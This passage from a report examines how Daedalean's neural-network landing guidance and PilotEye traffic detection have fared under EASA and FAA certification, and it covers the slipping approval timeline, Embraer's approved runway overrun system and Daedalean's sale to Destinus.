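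Rejecting unfamiliar images is therefore much less of a safeguard here than in pilot assistance, where the pilot can land by eye. With three cameras, the alignment system can tolerate one rejected image, but a sudden change in light could cause all three filters to reject their images at once. The system would then lose its steering data while the aircraft was still moving fast. Paul and colleagues assign level A whether or not a human can override the autopilot, so in this example moving from EASA's Level 3 to Level 2 does not reduce the assurance required.

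An argument based on the Overarching Properties would have exposed a weakness in the landing project. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated error bounds for the runway extractor and drew fault trees for the system, but never connected the two. An applicant using the properties would have to explain how the network's error rate supports the claim that wrong guidance is rare enough.

Intent would also have been difficult to establish because some requirements were ambiguous, such as the one about runways "completely visible in the image", and a network can't correctly implement a requirement that its developers interpret in two ways.

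Innocuity fits neural networks least well of the three properties, because nobody can sort millions of parameters into those that serve a requirement and those that do not. The applicant would have to argue from the system's behaviour, for example by showing what it does when no runway is in view. The Florida prototype, which briefly tracked a river, would have failed even this simple test. EASA lists a related challenge, the absence of "unintended behaviour", among those its guidance addresses, but it does not make innocuity one of three properties on which the whole case depends.

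EASA's approach requires an applicant to plan the learning process, manage the data, estimate generalization, verify the converted network, and assess human factors and ethics. The Overarching Properties do not require any of these activities. A developer could omit one if the argument held without it. This allows for new techniques but makes approval depend more on how well the assessor can spot a missing premise. With a list of objectives, the assessor can at least see that a test set or a labelling record is missing.

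Applicants could combine the two approaches by using the records from the W-shaped process as evidence for the premises of an argument. They would still need to agree with the authority on how much error is acceptable. The alignment network makes much larger errors at night, so under either approach applicants would have to improve the network, prohibit its use in the dark, or show that the aircraft can tolerate those errors.

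## Daedalean's attempt to certify a product

In December 2021, Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. The application covered only traffic detection. No application for the landing system is publicly known, although the FAA report and the Florida flights had made that system better documented than traffic detection.

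### What a supplemental type certificate covers

An aviation authority approves the design of an aircraft model by issuing a type certificate. A company that later wants to make a major change to the design, such as adding safety-critical equipment, needs a supplemental type certificate (STC). According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, an STC applies to a specific aircraft model and covers the company's flight software, databases and hardware.

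The CoDANN reports describe a development process, and the FAA report describes a prototype running on a commercial computer. Neither project involved asking an authority to find that a finished product complied with the rules. An STC applicant must show compliance for the whole installation, including parts unrelated to machine learning. For example, the equipment must pass the environmental tests in DO-160, which cover heat, vibration and lightning. Daedalean says regulators treat missing evidence as work not done, so an applicant could not acknowledge having no test set and carry on, as the landing project's team could.

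The authorities check the work in four "stage of involvement" audits. In a conventional software project, the first audit reviews the plans, the second the development, the third the verification and the fourth the completed evidence.

According to Daedalean's website, the FAA issued an Issue Paper in April 2022 and EASA issued a Certification Review Item to address questions that the existing rules don't cover. The company expected the process to end with a certificate that cited the new neural network policy as an alternative means of compliance, which the FAA's rules allow.

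### The partnership with Avidyne

Aerospace Testing International reports that Dan Schwinn, Avidyne's president, visited Daedalean in Zurich in 2018, and that the two companies formed their partnership in 2020. In Avidyne's announcement, Schwinn said that Daedalean would contribute its neural networks and certification methods, and Avidyne would contribute its experience of designing, manufacturing and certifying hardware. The first products were to include landing guidance and traffic detection.

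PilotEye has one camera facing forward and one on each side of the aircraft, according to AIN (2022). Its neural network looks for anything in the air that could be a hazard, including gliders and drones that do not broadcast their position and so do not appear on ordinary traffic displays.

Avidyne is the STC applicant and supervises the project. It must also show that the hardware meets the standards, except for a configurable chip (FPGA) that Daedalean designed. Daedalean is responsible for the FPGA, the neural networks, the conventional software and the system-level work under ARP4754A. The application covers a list of aircraft models, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. EASA agreed to validate the approval concurrently, reviewing the evidence alongside the FAA instead of after it.

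The companies applied for design assurance level C. Daedalean wanted to seek a higher level later, and wrote that moving from level C to level A adds verification steps but does not change the implementation steps. That is a fair description of conventional software, for which DO-178C adds only nine objectives between the two levels, but collecting the extra test data for a neural network could easily take more work than everything done for level C.

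### Why traffic detection came first

Both companies began with functions that advise a pilot. EASA's 2021 guidance covered only systems that assist a person, and failures are less severe when a pilot can overrule the system. Luuk van Dijk, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Aviation Today that such functions sound like a modest first step but "carry actual safety risks". He thought the company had enough guidance "to file a real application for a real system", but said the regulator would have the last word.

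This does not explain why traffic detection went ahead of landing guidance, since both could be advisory and both were planned for level C. Neither company appears to have given a reason, but several facts favoured traffic detection:

- Avidyne had already certified conventional traffic advisory systems.
- PilotEye's output could go to any display that accepts standard traffic data, as Avionics News (2023) points out, so many cockpits already had a suitable screen.
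- An industry standard, DO-365, lists encounters between aircraft that engineers can use as test cases. Daedalean built hundreds of scenarios this way, using simulations, real video and real video altered to suit a particular case.

By July 2022, Schwinn was describing runway detection as another use of the technology, one that might eventually allow instrument approaches based on PilotEye's cameras.

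### The company's own computing hardware

PilotEye uses an FPGA, and CoDANN II explains why Daedalean preferred such chips. In 2024, the company's director of engineering presented a design called the Daedalean Tensor Accelerator at Embedded World, a trade fair for embedded computing, according to Future Transport News' *Latest Daedalean News*. A tensor accelerator is a circuit specialized for the multiplications and additions in a neural network. PilotEye's FPGA may use this design, though neither account links the two. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that Daedalean also published a white paper with Intel on computing hardware for machine learning in aircraft.

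Bas Gouverneur, who became chief executive in September 2024, told Scerri that the same cameras and computer could also detect power lines. If so, a customer could add functions without new equipment. Each added function would still need its own data, verification and approval.

### Targets and outcomes

Daedalean published a roadmap with three certification targets. The table compares them with what public sources show.

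| Target | Planned for | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic detection, level C | 2023 | Application in December 2021; two of four audits completed by mid-2025; no record of approval found |
| Landing guidance to assist a pilot, level C | 2023 | No record of an application or approval found |
| Direct control of the aircraft for emergency landings, level B | 2024 | No record of an application or approval found |

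Searches of news coverage, company announcements and EASA publications up to December 2026 found no record that EASA or the FAA had approved any Daedalean function based on machine learning. They also found no record of a refusal or a withdrawn application. The searches did not include the agencies' certificate registers, so they could have missed an unpublicized approval.

The level B target is lower than the level A that the FAA landing report assigned to guidance in an aircraft that lands itself. The lower level might be justified because an emergency system would operate only on the rare flights when the pilot could not fly, but the roadmap does not explain the choice.

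PilotEye's expected certification date slipped repeatedly. In July 2022 Schwinn hoped to certify it the following year, and in February 2023 Avionics News still described that as possible. Warwick later reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval at the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By June 2025 the expected date was the end of that year, according to AIN's largely promotional article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) and an interview Gouverneur gave at that month's Paris Airshow.

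That last forecast was optimistic. The first two audits had taken about three and a half years from the application, and *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, put the start of the third in summer 2025. If the audits followed the usual order, the authorities had reviewed the plans and the development but not yet all of the verification. The third audit would then be the first to examine in full how well the network performs on unseen images.

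EASA's forecasts slipped as well. In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, who manages its AI programme, said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes to him a later estimate that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. The description fits PilotEye, but the note does not name the product and appears to be an automated summary.

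### Reasons given for the delay

Certification was still planned for the current year, but Schwinn told Aerospace Testing International that "due to the novelty of the system there is some risk to that".

Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had begun testing the new concepts in practice before the PilotEye project, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress because they wanted to be aligned from the beginning. Two agencies working out a new method together would probably need longer than one agency applying an old one, though Gouverneur did not describe this as a cause of delay. AOPA wrote that the combination of AI with standard components added "a few extra hoops".

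In his interview with Scerri, Gouverneur called certification "the big unsolved debate in aviation" and said that Daedalean had developed a method with both regulators. He saw a large volume of high-quality data as the key to machine learning. The company had divided the world into regions and was flying an aeroplane and a helicopter over terrain from deserts to mountains in Europe and the United States to collect images and test the system. This suggests that data collection was still under way about six months before the expected approval, though some flights may have been for other products.

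Some of what he described would correct weaknesses in the landing project. Daedalean now verified each trained network on a separate dataset before locking it, whereas the landing team had no test set. The landing data had also included too few images of deserts. He gave less detail on another weakness. When Scerri asked about redundancy, he said that the system supported several cameras and that each kept working with insects or dust on part of the lens. He gave no measurements, and AOPA reports that performance declines as visibility gets worse.

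No explanation from EASA or the FAA has been found. The timing of their general guidance may have contributed, because EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper and the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, after the date Daedalean had originally set for its first certificate. The lack of binding rules is a weaker explanation, since the Issue Paper and the Certification Review Item were meant to let this project proceed without them.

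### An earlier approval for another company

While PilotEye was still uncertified, Embraer obtained approval for a simpler neural network function. Its Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. In December 2025, Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, announced a special condition for the system, which is a requirement for a feature that existing rules do not cover. ANAC classed the system as Level 1 AI and said it used multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with frozen parameters.

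Donald (2026) reports in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* that EASA approved ROAAS for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026. Donald mentions predictive algorithms but not neural networks, so we can only infer that EASA's approval covers the networks ANAC described. This inference is reasonable because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had named runway overrun alerts as the likely first AI application, followed by traffic detection.

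If the inference is correct, EASA can approve a neural network in a cockpit safety system under its present arrangements. But the case is little guide to how EASA would judge a camera system. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), the inputs to ROAAS include the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability, and the state of the runway. Engineers can calculate the right stopping distance from such quantities and check the network against it, but they cannot do the same for a photograph.

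### Landing guidance since the Florida flights

Daedalean continued to fly its landing guidance. A photograph published with Dubois's article shows the display on a tablet in an Eclipse business jet. In 2025, the company and the avionics manufacturer Moog flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation and finished with camera-based landing guidance.

The helicopter's landing sites were marked with an AprilTag, a printed pattern similar to a QR code. Finding a tag of known size and design is much easier than finding an unfamiliar runway, so the flights are weak evidence of whether the runway networks had improved. Gouverneur told Scerri that guidance to a runway or a marked site was more mature than finding an unmarked place to land. He gave no date for certifying either. AIN also describes a system in development that would warn pilots of vehicles,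 animals or people on a runway, which the original landing system did not do.

### The sale to Destinus

On 5 August 2025, the European drone developer Destinus announced an agreement to buy Daedalean for cash and stock. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* reports that Daedalean had more than 150 technical specialists and the two companies had already worked together. The sale was due to close by the end of the year. Destinus (2026) announced on 5 January that it had completed the purchase for CHF 180 million (about $225 million).

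Destinus said that Daedalean's staff and technology would continue to support civil aviation, including pilot assistance, navigation and safety-critical autonomy. The announcement, as published by ASDNews, is more specific about defence, listing navigation without satellites, target-seeking sensors for interceptors and cruise missiles, and the coordination of drone swarms. It does not mention PilotEye or landing guidance by name. Gouverneur became Destinus's chief military program officer.

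Military sales can earn money from the technology without a civil certificate. Before the company's sale closed, Gouverneur argued that "non-certified military markets" were good proving grounds, and that lessons from them improved the certified products. That may be true of the engineering, but military flights would be useful as evidence for an STC only if the system, conditions and records matched those in the application. The new owner's priorities could also draw engineers away from civil work. A Destinus spokesperson told AIN in August 2025 that the company was focused on uncrewed aircraft "primarily for the defense sector".

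News of Destinus in 2026 has mostly concerned weapons. In June, Aviation Week's *Debrief* described its push to become a full rival to the missile maker MBDA, and in October the company bought Perciv AI, a radar software developer, according to Aviation Week's *Destinus Acquires Perciv AI, Deepening Vertical Integration*. Searches found no 2026 reports on PilotEye's third or fourth audit or on landing guidance. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work names no approved product, but it also omits the Embraer system that EASA had approved two months earlier, so it is not evidence that PilotEye lacks approval.

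The sale may not have affected the application, because the applicant was Avidyne, which Destinus did not buy. By 2025, however, AOPA was describing PilotEye as having "originated" with the partnership, and Daedalean was also working to certify a helicopter version under its own brand, Ailumina Vista. It is not publicly known whether Avidyne is still pursuing the 2021 application.
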